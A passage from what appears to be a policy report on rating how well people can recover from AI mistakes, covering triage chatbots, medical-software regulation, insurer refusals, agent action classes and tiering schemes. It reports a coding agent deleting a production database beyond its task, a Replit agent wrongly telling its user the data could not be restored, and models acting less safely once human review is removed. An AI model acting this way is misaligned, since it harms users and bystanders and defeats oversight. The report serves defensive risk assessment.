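| Woman whose doctor uses a tool | Mainly the doctor | Before treatment, if there is time to check | The doctor's own judgement or a second opinion |
| Woman whose insurer refuses care | She and her doctor | When the refusal arrives | An appeal, or paying for the care herself |

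The man can go to hospital without anyone's approval, but he may not know that he should. The woman with the insurer knows about the refusal at once but can't get the care. Asking only whether the patient can opt out would miss both problems.

### What a chatbot told patients with emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how well it judges urgency. They wrote 60 case descriptions, varied details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms, and collected 960 answers. Each answer had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department.

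In the clear emergencies, the chatbot recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. That figure covers only two illnesses. The chatbot made this error in 28 of 32 answers about an asthma attack like the man's, sending the patient to the emergency department in the other four, and in 5 of 32 answers about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. It made no such errors in a separate set of 128 answers about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta. Pooling all six illnesses would lower the rate to 17%. Neither percentage measures how often the chatbot fails real patients, because the researchers chose the cases.

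The asthma answers show why a patient might not notice the mistake. In one, the chatbot correctly identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of trouble with breathing, then played it down. In others, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A layperson would probably find this reasoning convincing. If the attack became life-threatening after six hours, a man who followed the advice to wait 24 hours would be 18 hours late.

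Having someone else in the room doesn't always help. When family or friends played down the symptoms in borderline cases, the share of answers that changed rose from 3% to 13%. Slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, though nearly all the answers given after such remarks stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. A rater should therefore consider what a relative is likely to say before counting them as help.

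The chatbot's own alarm was also unreliable. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same case. A rating of exit capacity should give little credit to an alarm that depends on irrelevant details.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test's format, which required the chatbot to choose a letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. A real conversation might have established whether the man was getting worse. Experiments on models with public weights support this criticism, because internal features linked to medicine were active while a model read the case but inactive when it chose a letter.

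Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that an open conversation might produce more qualified advice, but argue that real users describe their symptoms less completely, which would make errors more likely. The test is therefore good evidence that a patient can receive dangerous reassurance, but weak evidence about how often this happens. The first point matters more for rating exit capacity, because the rating concerns what the patient could do once the advice was wrong.

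Even correct advice may not get a patient to safety. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of patients whom a triage tool rated as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or not needed it, but a rater can't assume that everyone who receives a warning will act on it.

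### How device regulators grade medical software

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of national regulators, published *Software as a Medical Device*, which sets out a grid for grading software that has a medical purpose of its own and isn't part of a physical device. The grid combines the seriousness of the patient's situation with how far the software's output determines what happens next. Software in Category IV has the greatest potential impact.

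| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

Software "drives" care if it guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. It "informs" care if it offers information or options that won't trigger action soon. A program that reads brain scans to choose treatment for an acute stroke is in Category IV, while one that stores blood pressure readings for a doctor to review later is in Category I.

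The grid accounts for patients' ability to get away from harm through its rating of their situation. A situation is critical when accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability, and the user may have little time to think about the output. In a serious situation, treatment is normally less urgent, so the user has a chance to detect a wrong recommendation. IMDRF also treats a situation as critical if the patients are fragile, as children may be.

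The help available can also change the category. IMDRF treats a serious situation as critical if laypeople use the software without a professional's support. An app that judges the urgency of a serious condition would be in Category II if a nurse supported its users and Category III if they were alone. Similarly, the care-home score became worse when fewer staff could help. But IMDRF applies this rule loosely. It puts an app that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes in Category II, which fits the rule only if a professional is supporting them.

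The grid does not measure the model's ability, so two programs with the same stated purpose get the same category even if one is far more capable. This makes it a closer precedent for the strong form of the proposal than fire codes, which also grade the hazard. But the category depends on what the manufacturer says the software is for. A company can describe a chatbot as a source of general information while its users rely on it to decide whether to go to hospital.

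The grid is still in use. IMDRF (2026) lists the European Union, Australia, Brazil and China among the members that had implemented it by September 1, 2026, and the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan among those that had partly done so. Members reported their own status. IMDRF intended the grid as a common reference, so a category doesn't by itself impose legal duties.

A supplement, IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), adds questions that a recovery-based rating would also need, including whether the user has enough time to review the basis for an output and whether a wrong output could cause irreversible deterioration. IMDRF also notes that experts have no agreed way to estimate how often software will fail, and suggests setting the probability of failure to 1 and then considering the consequences, including how likely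 harm would be. A rating of exit capacity also starts by assuming that the software fails.

The case of the woman whose insurer refused to pay probably falls outside IMDRF's categories. IMDRF's definition of a medical purpose covers activities such as diagnosis, monitoring and treatment, but not deciding who pays for treatment, even though a refusal can keep a patient from care just as a wrong diagnosis can.

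### When the clinician is the safeguard

American law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check its recommendations. The software must meet four conditions, set by a 2016 law:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
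4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). For the fourth condition, it recommends a plain-language description of how the developer built and tested the software, what data the software uses, and what information is missing for the particular patient.

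Urgent decisions fail the fourth condition. FDA reasons that a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. But it would oversee a program with the same functions that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. Similarly, it would oversee a program that recommends a course of care for acute back pain after an injury, but not one for chronic back pain.

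The two cases in each pair could involve equally capable models, but only one gives the doctor time to catch a mistake before it harms the patient. A recovery-based tier is supposed to capture this difference.

FDA still does not define when a decision is "time critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary. One workable test would compare the time available with the time needed, as the care-home researchers did. If a doctor needs ten minutes to check a recommendation but must act within three, her review isn't a safeguard, however clear the explanation is.

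FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. In text reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), FDA explains that this bias can lead a clinician to follow wrong advice, or to fail to act because the software gave no prompt. FDA says the bias increases in urgent situations.

A missing prompt is especially hard to catch. IMDRF gives the example of software that searches health records for prediabetes and shows doctors only the patients above a risk threshold. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, and the software flags 80 of them along with 50 healthy people. A doctor who reviews all 130 can dismiss the 50 false alarms, but the software never shows her the 20 patients it missed. IMDRF still considers the risk fairly low, because prediabetes isn't urgent and routine care offers other chances to find it. Missed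 cases would be much more dangerous in software that looked for sepsis.

The fourth condition also concerns what the software enables a clinician to do, but a busy doctor may never open the explanation. FDA's account of automation bias is an argument about human behaviour and doesn't include the rate at which clinicians catch errors. That rate could matter as much as the software's accuracy. Suppose one tool is wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, and doctors catch 8 of the mistakes. A more accurate tool is wrong in 5, but doctors trust it more and catch 1. Four errors per 100 cases then reach patients with the more accurate tool, compared with two with the first.

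A hospital could measure the rate by planting wrong recommendations in simulated cases, without warning clinicians, and counting how many they catch during an ordinary workload. Until someone has run this test for a tool, the rater should give only limited credit for a doctor's review, and none where the doctor has no time for it.

The exemption doesn't cover the man with asthma, because FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. Such software doesn't always go through FDA review, since under other policies the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some lower-risk products. Covington notes that the 2026 guidance still deals only with tools for professionals. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

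### An appeal that few patients use

The woman leaving hospital has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the US government's Medicare insurance, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. These plans often require prior authorization, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before paying for it. If the insurer refuses, she can appeal to it.

KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by a health policy research organisation, shows that insurers' refusals are rarely appealed. In 2024 insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly overturned 80.7% of those they reconsidered.

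About 380,000 of roughly 470,000 appeals succeeded at least in part, which is about 9% of all refusals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. The 80% success rate doesn't show how many of those were mistakes, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and a successful appeal may mean only that the first request lacked a document. But if even one in ten of the unappealed refusals was wrong, that would be about 360,000 patients, nearly as many as the appeals helped.

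These figures cover all refusals and don't identify those in which an insurer used AI, so they can't show how many refusals AI caused or whether it made them less accurate. They do show that most refusals can stand even when patients have a right to appeal and most appeals succeed. Better evidence about AI may come from a government pilot that began in January 2026 and is testing AI and other technology for prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states.

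A low number of appeals is also poor evidence that the refusals are right. In traditional Medicare in 2022, only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment were appealed, but 64% of those appeals succeeded. For non-emergency ambulance transport, 20% of refusals were appealed and 26% of those appeals succeeded. An operator that cites a lack of complaints as proof of accuracy should have to check a sample of cases without complaints.

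Speed matters as much as the success rate. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven calendar days to answer a standard request, down from 14. If the woman needs to start her nursing care within five days, an insurer could meet the seven-day deadline and still answer two days too late. Any appeal would add to the delay.

If the insurer refuses immediately and the appeal takes 30 days, the decision will come 25 days too late. If the appeal takes 72 hours, she has two days left. Those two days must also cover everything else she has to do:

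days left = time available − (time to prepare the appeal + time for the decision + time to arrange care)

If her doctor needs two days to write a supporting letter and the nursing facility needs one day to admit her, even the 72-hour appeal would get her admitted only after six days, and she has five. The same appeal would be quick enough for a patient who could wait a month. A rater therefore has to set the deadline by the patient's condition, because a single rating for "has a right of appeal" would be wrong for one of these two patients.

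KFF's figures can't show how often this happens, because the government has not collected the data by type of service. An overturned refusal counts as a success even if the approval arrived after the patient had gone home without care. Insurers are now reporting more detail in a pilot, which the government expects to extend to all plans in 2027. Rating exit capacity would also require data on when each patient needed the treatment and when the approval came.

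### When refusing the tool does the harm

Withholding a chatbot can do permanent harm, just as delaying a sepsis tool can. The man with asthma may have no doctor to call at night and might have gone back to bed if he had not asked the chatbot.

Human triage is also fallible. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses with two older AI models in sorting children by urgency, using physicians' ratings as the standard. Nurses matched the physicians in 53% of cases, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4o in 76%, and xAI's Grok 3 in 47%. Matching physicians' ratings doesn't necessarily lead to better outcomes for children, but these results are a good reason to judge a tool against the care that patients would otherwise get.

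The systematic review of triage tools in primary care offers some direct evidence of benefit. One study found that patients reached appropriate care sooner during a COVID-19 surge. Across the studies, the tools rated between 2% and 17% of cases as less urgent than they were, and no study reported a serious adverse event attributable to AI. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the studies defined errors differently and one reviewed only 126 assessments, so it could easily have missed a rare death.

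The balance depends on whom the tool helps and whom it misleads. Suppose 1,000 people have an emergency at night, and 600 of them would go to hospital without any advice. A chatbot persuades 200 of the other 400 to go, but wrongly reassures 50 of the 600, who stay at home. With the chatbot, 750 people get to hospital. Banning it would keep 150 more people at home, but leaving it unchanged would mean that 50 people who would have gone to hospital without it don't go.

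A low rating for exit capacity is therefore a reason to make the tool's mistakes easier to escape before considering a ban. The man with asthma, for example, could be told which signs mean he should go to hospital at once, whatever the chatbot has said about his condition so far. Some of the resulting visits would be unnecessary. ChatGPT Health already errs towards caution with minor problems, recommending more care than necessary in 65% of the clearly non-urgent answers, but it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. It has room to be more cautious about worsening breathing.

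## Rating recovery when an AI agent acts for someone

Someone who reads an AI model's draft before sending it can stop a bad email. If she lets an AI agent send emails for her, she may not find a mistake until somebody replies. Suppose a tenant asks an agent to clear her inbox, and it wrongly tells her landlord that she is moving out at the end of the month. Two days later, the landlord offers the flat to someone else. She has only those two days to notice and correct the email, so if she checks her sent mail once a week, she will probably be too late.

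Correcting the mistake may then harm another person. The new tenant may have given notice on his old flat because of the landlord's offer, so he could lose his home if the landlord withdraws the offer. He never used the agent and may not know it exists, so a rating that covers only the agent's user would leave out the harm to him.

### Five classes of action

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that edits files or sends messages. Waghmare and Sufi rate each call by what it would take to recover from it. They define five classes, R0 to R4, and suggest how freely an agent should act in each. The table applies their definitions to five common actions.

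| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone | Reading a file |
| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then tell the user | Editing a saved file after copying the old version |
| R2, compensable | A further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget | Refunding an order, if the shop can charge the customer again |
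| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Deleting a database that only the hosting company can restore |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone | Emailing a stranger |

An action belongs in R1 only if it meets all three conditions for full restoration: a complete record, the authority to restore what was changed, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. An email to a stranger fails the third condition as soon as the stranger reads it. Operators may not lower the class of a disclosure.

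The other examples could change class with the circumstances. If the agent can't save a copy of the file before editing it, the edit becomes R4. A mistaken refund is R3 if the shop has to ask the customer to pay again, since the customer may refuse. Deleting a database is R4 if nobody has a backup. Even reading a file can matter later, because the agent could pass on private data. The software that Waghmare and Sufi tested therefore treats most messages to outsiders later in the same session as R4.

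An action with several effects takes the class of the worst one, and an unclassified tool counts as R4. Canada's questionnaire instead gives unknown answers the lowest score. Waghmare and Sufi's default is safer for affected people, though it will sometimes delay a harmless action.

They are less cautious about notifications. If a change also sends a notice, they classify the change only by whether the agent can reverse it. Suppose an agent cancels a meeting by mistake and the calendar notifies ten guests. The agent can restore the meeting in a second, but one guest may already have given up her train ticket. A recovery-based tier should count her loss as well.

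### How reliable the classes are

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools that agents can call. They put 333 in R0, 115 in R4, and the other 88 in the three classes between. These counts don't show how often agents use each tool.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 of the ratings matched the original class, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Most of the agreement was at the two ends of the scale, where 58 of the 68 tools originally in R0 or R4 kept their class, compared with 17 of the 80 in the middle.

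Agreement was lowest for R1. The sample included all 31 tools in that class, and Sufi kept only one there and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Under the suggested rules, an agent could have used all 31 without asking first, but after the review it would have had to ask before using 30 of them. Many of the disagreements depended on whether an outsider might see the change and who could reverse it.

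The review can't show which set of ratings is right. Sufi is a co-author of the scheme, and for 139 of the tools he approved ratings that an AI model had proposed. The sample included every tool in R1 and R2, where agreement was poor, so the match rate for all 536 tools could be higher. The review is still a reason not to trust an untested "restorable" label.

Restoring an earlier state can also do damage. Suppose an agent makes a mistake while editing a report at nine o'clock, and a colleague adds a paragraph at ten. Restoring the copy saved before nine removes both the mistake and the paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi ran eight tests in which someone changed a file after the agent did, and restoring the whole saved copy erased the later work in all eight. A method that merged the two versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's edit. When both edits were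 on the same line, the method stopped and left the file for a person to resolve.

The same thing happened with a database. Deleting a table that the agent had created returned the database to exactly its state before the agent acted, but it also deleted a row added to the table later. A rater therefore has to check both whether the mistake can be removed and whether other people keep what they have done since.

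### How often agents do something irreversible

The best available figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used the company's model Claude to label 998,481 tool calls from its own customers. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Even when few actions are irreversible, a large share of tasks can include one. If every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 50 actions would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster, so a task that involves writing to customers will nearly always include one, while many coding tasks will include none. An operator should count the irreversible actions in its own deployment rather than rely on the average.

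The figure is also rough. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often test and undo changes. Claude saw only the context of each call, so it would often have been unable to tell whether a backup existed or someone had already relied on the result. Anthropic also couldn't distinguish real actions from tests. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and the company expects agents to spread into riskier work.

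### Approval requests and the people who answer them

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) for organisations that use agents. The framework includes reversibility among the factors that determine how severe an agent's mistakes could be. It notes that a change may be hard to reverse if it creates obligations to others, as a contract or a sale does. It recommends human approval before irreversible actions, including permanent deletions, payments and messages.

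These approval requests protect no one unless people read them. Waghmare and Sufi used records of an agent carrying out 1,209 harmless tasks to count how often it would have had to ask for approval. A rule based on their classes would have produced 1,904 requests, slightly more than the 1,895 from a simpler rule requiring approval before any change. Only 119 of the 770 tasks that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request.

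The class-based rule did better than the simpler rule on tasks where an outsider had tried to manipulate the agent. It would have stopped all 29 harmful actions that Waghmare and Sufi could trace, while the simpler rule would have stopped 18. The whole difference came from treating web visits as a possible way to leak data, so the result is weak evidence for the classes in general. All the records also came from one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now old.

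At about 1.6 requests per task, someone who gives an agent 40 tasks a day would get 63 requests. If each takes 30 seconds to judge properly, that is about half an hour of work, nearly all of it spent approving harmless actions, and the person would be tempted to approve everything. IMDA calls this alert fatigue and suggests tracking how often reviewers reject a request and how long they take to decide. A low rejection rate could mean that reviewers are approving requests without checking them, or that the agent is usually right. An operator could find out which by planting some wrong requests, as a hospital could do to test its doctors.

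Many users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving actions to monitoring them, and argues against rules that would require approval for every action. The company sells the product and would benefit from looser rules, but its argument makes sense for work that people can undo.

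Monitoring is much less useful for an irreversible action, which may finish before the user can interrupt it. The sensible approach is to let agents do restorable work without asking and save approval requests for R3 and R4, where a person's attention is most useful. This approach depends on accurate R1 ratings.

Dayos, a company in IMDA's guidance that automates office work, already works this way. It scored its internal IT requests on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer, and reviewers audit a sample every two weeks. In the middle tier, an engineer must approve each fix. The agent doesn't work on the top tier, which covers about 10% of requests and includes security changes.

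The example also shows that careful schemes can disagree. Dayos puts password resets and access requests in its lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. Waghmare and Sufi put changes to access and credentials in R3, where the agent must ask every time. Their caution is easier to defend for access, since an operator can withdraw a permission in seconds but can't make someone forget a salary file they have already opened. An audit two weeks later would find the mistake too late to reverse the disclosure.

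### Permanent harms and defenceless people

*AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) rates reversibility separately from how sensitive or defenceless the harmed party is. The researchers started with 157 recorded agent tasks. They changed one feature of a task at a time, such as the number of people affected or whether the agent's action was reversible, and asked 20 models what they would do next.

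One rating can indicate high risk while the other indicates low risk. Permanently deleting temporary files that nobody needs is irreversible, but the target isn't sensitive. Health records are sensitive even if a backup makes their deletion easy to reverse. To avoid counting the same fact twice, Shang and colleagues count backups only towards reversibility. Their rating of people's defencelessness covers age, technical knowledge and lack of power.

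That rating is narrower than exit capacity because it deliberately leaves out any protection around the person. A third rating, for oversight, covers whether anyone can review or stop the action before it takes effect. A rater would need both ratings to judge exit capacity, because a child, though easily harmed, can still be safe if an adult has to approve each purchase.

Oversight also affected what the models did. Among 86 cases that models had at first handled safely, 45 became unsafe when the researchers removed the chance to review the action. Increasing the number of people or things affected turned only 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe, so random variation probably doesn't explain the effect of removing review. In one scenario, models at first held back from sending customers' personal data to an outsider, but sent it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and was no longer available.

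When a user hands over a task and leaves, nobody is there to catch a mistake, and the agent may also be more likely to make one. A rater therefore shouldn't assume that an agent will behave as well unattended as it did in a supervised trial.

The test covers only the model's next step in a written scenario, and AI models judged whether that step was safe. These judges agreed with human raters in 79% of a checked sample. Newer models have replaced the ones that Shang and colleagues tested, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

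### A deleted database that came back

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written incident entry, reports that the outage lasted 30 hours and disrupted PocketOS's customers.

The database was on servers run by Railway, a hosting company. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account. The agent was working on something unrelated and decided that a deletion would help. It found an access key on the user's computer, and the key happened to give access to the whole account. A person who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the agent used a different route, where deletion took effect immediately with "no way to undo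 it".

At first Railway indicated that it couldn't recover the database or its backups, according to Tom's Hardware. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand. Days later Railway restored everything. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable to the customer, and that Railway also keeps copies elsewhere in case of disaster.

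The deletion was therefore R3, although a rater who relied on Railway's first answer would have called it R4. The data was recovered, but a rental business that couldn't see its bookings during the 30-hour outage may have turned customers away. Restoring the database would not recover those lost rentals.

Other Railway customers got different answers. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), posted on the company's support forum earlier that month, describes deleting the wrong database by the same route. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS recovery, a third customer hoped for the same help in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (docrocket-mad). To a business that has lost its bookings, this kind of deletion looks the same as the one PocketOS suffered, but the reply was that Railway could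 do nothing, because a command inside the database had destroyed the data and the storage around it was intact.

Agents can be wrong about recovery too. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database of records on more than 1,200 executives. The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, an entrepreneur who was trying out the agent. The agent told him that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself. If he had believed the agent, he might not have tried to recover it.

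The best evidence of recoverability is a test. Before an agent gets access to a database, the operator can delete a copy of it by every route the agent could use, restore it, and time the recovery. This would show whether recovery works and whether it is fast enough. A statement from the hosting company that the data can be recovered is weaker evidence, and the same statement from the agent is weaker still.

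Railway now delays deletions by 48 hours, both on its website and on the route the agent used, though this doesn't protect data destroyed by a command inside the database. The delay gives a company enough time to notice a deletion that stops its website working, but it may be too short for anyone to notice the loss of an archive that staff open once a year.

### When an agent buys the wrong thing

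Payments have an unusually well-developed system for reversing mistakes, but lawmakers designed it mainly for theft and bank errors. Suppose an American asks her AI agent to book a hotel in Portland, Maine, and it books a non-refundable room in Portland, Oregon, for $540. Her chances of getting the money back depend partly on whether the payment legally counts as unauthorised or as an authorised mistake.

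If a thief had made the booking from her bank account, she would have strong protection. Regulation E, the American rules for electronic transfers, defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone else starts "without actual authority" and that doesn't benefit the consumer. Bits about Money's *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes* explains that the bank has to correct such a transfer at its own cost, with caps on what the consumer can lose. According to *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, these protections also cover transfers made with login details that a criminal stole or tricked someone into revealing.

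Her own agent is different, because she gave it the means to pay. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the law presumes such a transfer is authorised even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. Credit cards have separate rules, but the result is probably similar. A card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had "apparent authority", meaning they reasonably seemed to be acting for the cardholder. Cardholders can also dispute some purchases, for example when a seller doesn't deliver what it agreed to. That wouldn't help here, because the hotel in Oregon is offering the room the agent booked.

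Not all lawyers consider the question settled. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, points out that Regulation E also makes banks responsible for "incorrect" transfers, and warns that banks may end up covering agents' mistakes unintentionally. The traveller would struggle to win with this argument, since her bank sent the right amount to the right hotel. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, says the existing protections have "an uncertain application to agentic payments". Until a court or regulator decides, a cautious rater should assume that people can recover nothing under payment law when their own agent makes an honest mistake.

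Consumer law can help where payment law doesn't. Shoppers in the European Union can generally cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, as the European consumer group BEUC describes in its *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026). If an agent bought the wrong lamp, the agent's owner could return it, though she might have to pay the postage. The right doesn't cover hotel rooms booked for particular dates, so the traveller would be no better off in Europe.

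Fourteen days is also too short if nobody notices the purchase. The owner sees a lamp when it arrives, but a subscription may first appear on a bank statement 30 days later. The same right to cancel could therefore justify a rating of R2 for the lamp and a worse rating for the subscription. A message from the agent after each purchase would make the subscription easier to cancel in time, if the owner reads it.

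The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would cover AI agents that act for consumers, but Parliament and the EU's member governments have not yet taken positions on it (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). Chargeflow (2026), a company that sells services for handling payment disputes, says the main additions for agents are disclosure of conflicts of interest and settings that let consumers control the agents. Those measures could prevent some bad purchases, but going by that summary, they wouldn't add a way to get the money back. Chargeflow also reports that Visa's October 2026 rules give agent platforms new duties but don't create separate dispute rules for purchases by agents.

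A general right to refunds for agents' mistakes would have a drawback too, because sellers would sometimes bear the loss. If the traveller found the error on the day of her trip and her bank took back the $540, the hotel would lose money after keeping the room free and perhaps turning away another guest. If she found it an hour after booking, the hotel would probably have lost nothing. It is fairest to reverse a purchase before the seller has relied on it, but when an agent does the buying, the buyer may not know about the purchase by then.

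## Combining the ratings into a tier and setting its protections

An AI agent that books a non-refundable hotel room in the wrong city gets two poor ratings. The purchase is difficult to reverse, because the hotel would have to agree to a refund, and the traveller can't stop it in time if she doesn't know about it. Someone has to combine those two ratings into a single tier to decide which protections the agent needs. They could add the ratings, use the worst one, or look up the combination in a grid, and these methods can produce very different results.

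### Adding up, taking the worst, or using a grid

Suppose a hospital rates an AI triage tool from 0 to 10 on five risks, with 10 the worst, and requires strict protections if the total reaches 50% of the maximum. The tool scores 10 for reversibility, because a missed emergency can kill, and 10 for exit capacity, because patients can't tell that it has ranked them wrongly. It scores 1 each for data security, staff training and record-keeping. The total is 23 out of 50, or 46%, so the tool avoids the strict protections. A tool that scored 5 on everything would need them, although its mistakes would do much less damage.

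Weights help, but adding questions dilutes them. If the hospital doubles the weight of reversibility and exit capacity, the triage tool's score rises to 61%. If the hospital then adds ten questions and the tool scores 1 on each, the score falls to 31%. Canada's questionnaire has the same weakness, since a system with the worst possible impact can still be placed in the second-lowest level.

Letting the worst rating decide the tier prevents this. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes this rule for research on AI systems that deceive people. Its scheme borrows from the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Raters score each project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions, and the highest score sets the level. The dimensions are how many ethical principles the project could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether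 anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are.

Starace and colleagues rated eight published projects, with each project's highest score setting its level. One project, which trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, scored 3, 2, 2, 1 and 2. The average would put it at level 2, alongside an AI that bluffs in the party game Werewolf. The highest score puts it at level 3, where researchers must also develop ways to detect and counter the deception. Using a rounded average would have put two of the eight projects a level lower.

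The rule is deliberately cautious, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it may classify some projects too strictly. Rating errors make this more likely, because a single mistaken 3 is enough to raise the level. If a project deserves a 2 on all five dimensions, but raters mistakenly give a 3 on each one time in ten, the chance of at least one mistaken 3 is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Starace and colleagues did all the rating themselves, so it isn't known how often other raters would agree.

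Using the worst rating to set the tier is also a poor way to judge recovery, because a good exit can make up for poor reversibility. It would put an adult's email-writing aid in the top tier with a chatbot that talks to suicidal teenagers, even though the adult checks every draft.

A grid sets the tier separately for each combination of ratings, so its designers can let an easy exit lower the tier for irreversible harm without letting good record-keeping do the same. However, grids grow quickly as ratings are added. A grid for two ratings, one with four levels and one with three, has 12 cells, but a grid for five ratings with four levels each has 1,024. Grids are therefore practical only for a few ratings that affect one another.

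### How carmakers grade hazards

Carmakers already use a grid that includes people's ability to avoid harm. It comes from ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the international standard for electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate each hazard on severity, exposure (the probability of being in a situation where the failure would be dangerous) and controllability (whether people could react in time to avoid the harm). The standard defines four grades, from A to D, with the strictest safety requirements at D.

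The table shows the grades for the most severe class of harm, in which people may die. It comes from *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the American road safety regulator.

| Probability of the situation | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | B | C | D |
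| Medium | A | B | C |
| Low | No grade | A | B |
| Very low | No grade | No grade | A |

A hazard with the highest severity and exposure ratings drops from grade D to grade B if people can easily control it. According to *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), an airbag that goes off by mistake is a D and a failed brake light is a B. Controllability covers passengers and people near the car as well as the driver, so it includes people who never chose to use the system.

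*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that engineers can get the same grades as the grid by adding the three ratings. A total of 10 is a D, 9 a C, 8 a B and 7 an A, and a zero on any rating means no grade. A fatal hazard that nobody can control therefore gets only an A if the situation is rare enough. That may be reasonable for cars, where engineers have long records of how people drive, but it would be risky for a new AI system whose failures nobody can yet predict.

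Engineers also use the worst-case rule, but at a later step. Brewer and colleagues considered a lane-centring system, which steers to keep a car in its lane, in 48 driving situations. They used the grid to grade each combination of hazard and situation, then gave each hazard its worst grade across the situations. An AI operator could likewise use a grid to rate each harm to each group of people, then give the deployment the highest resulting tier.

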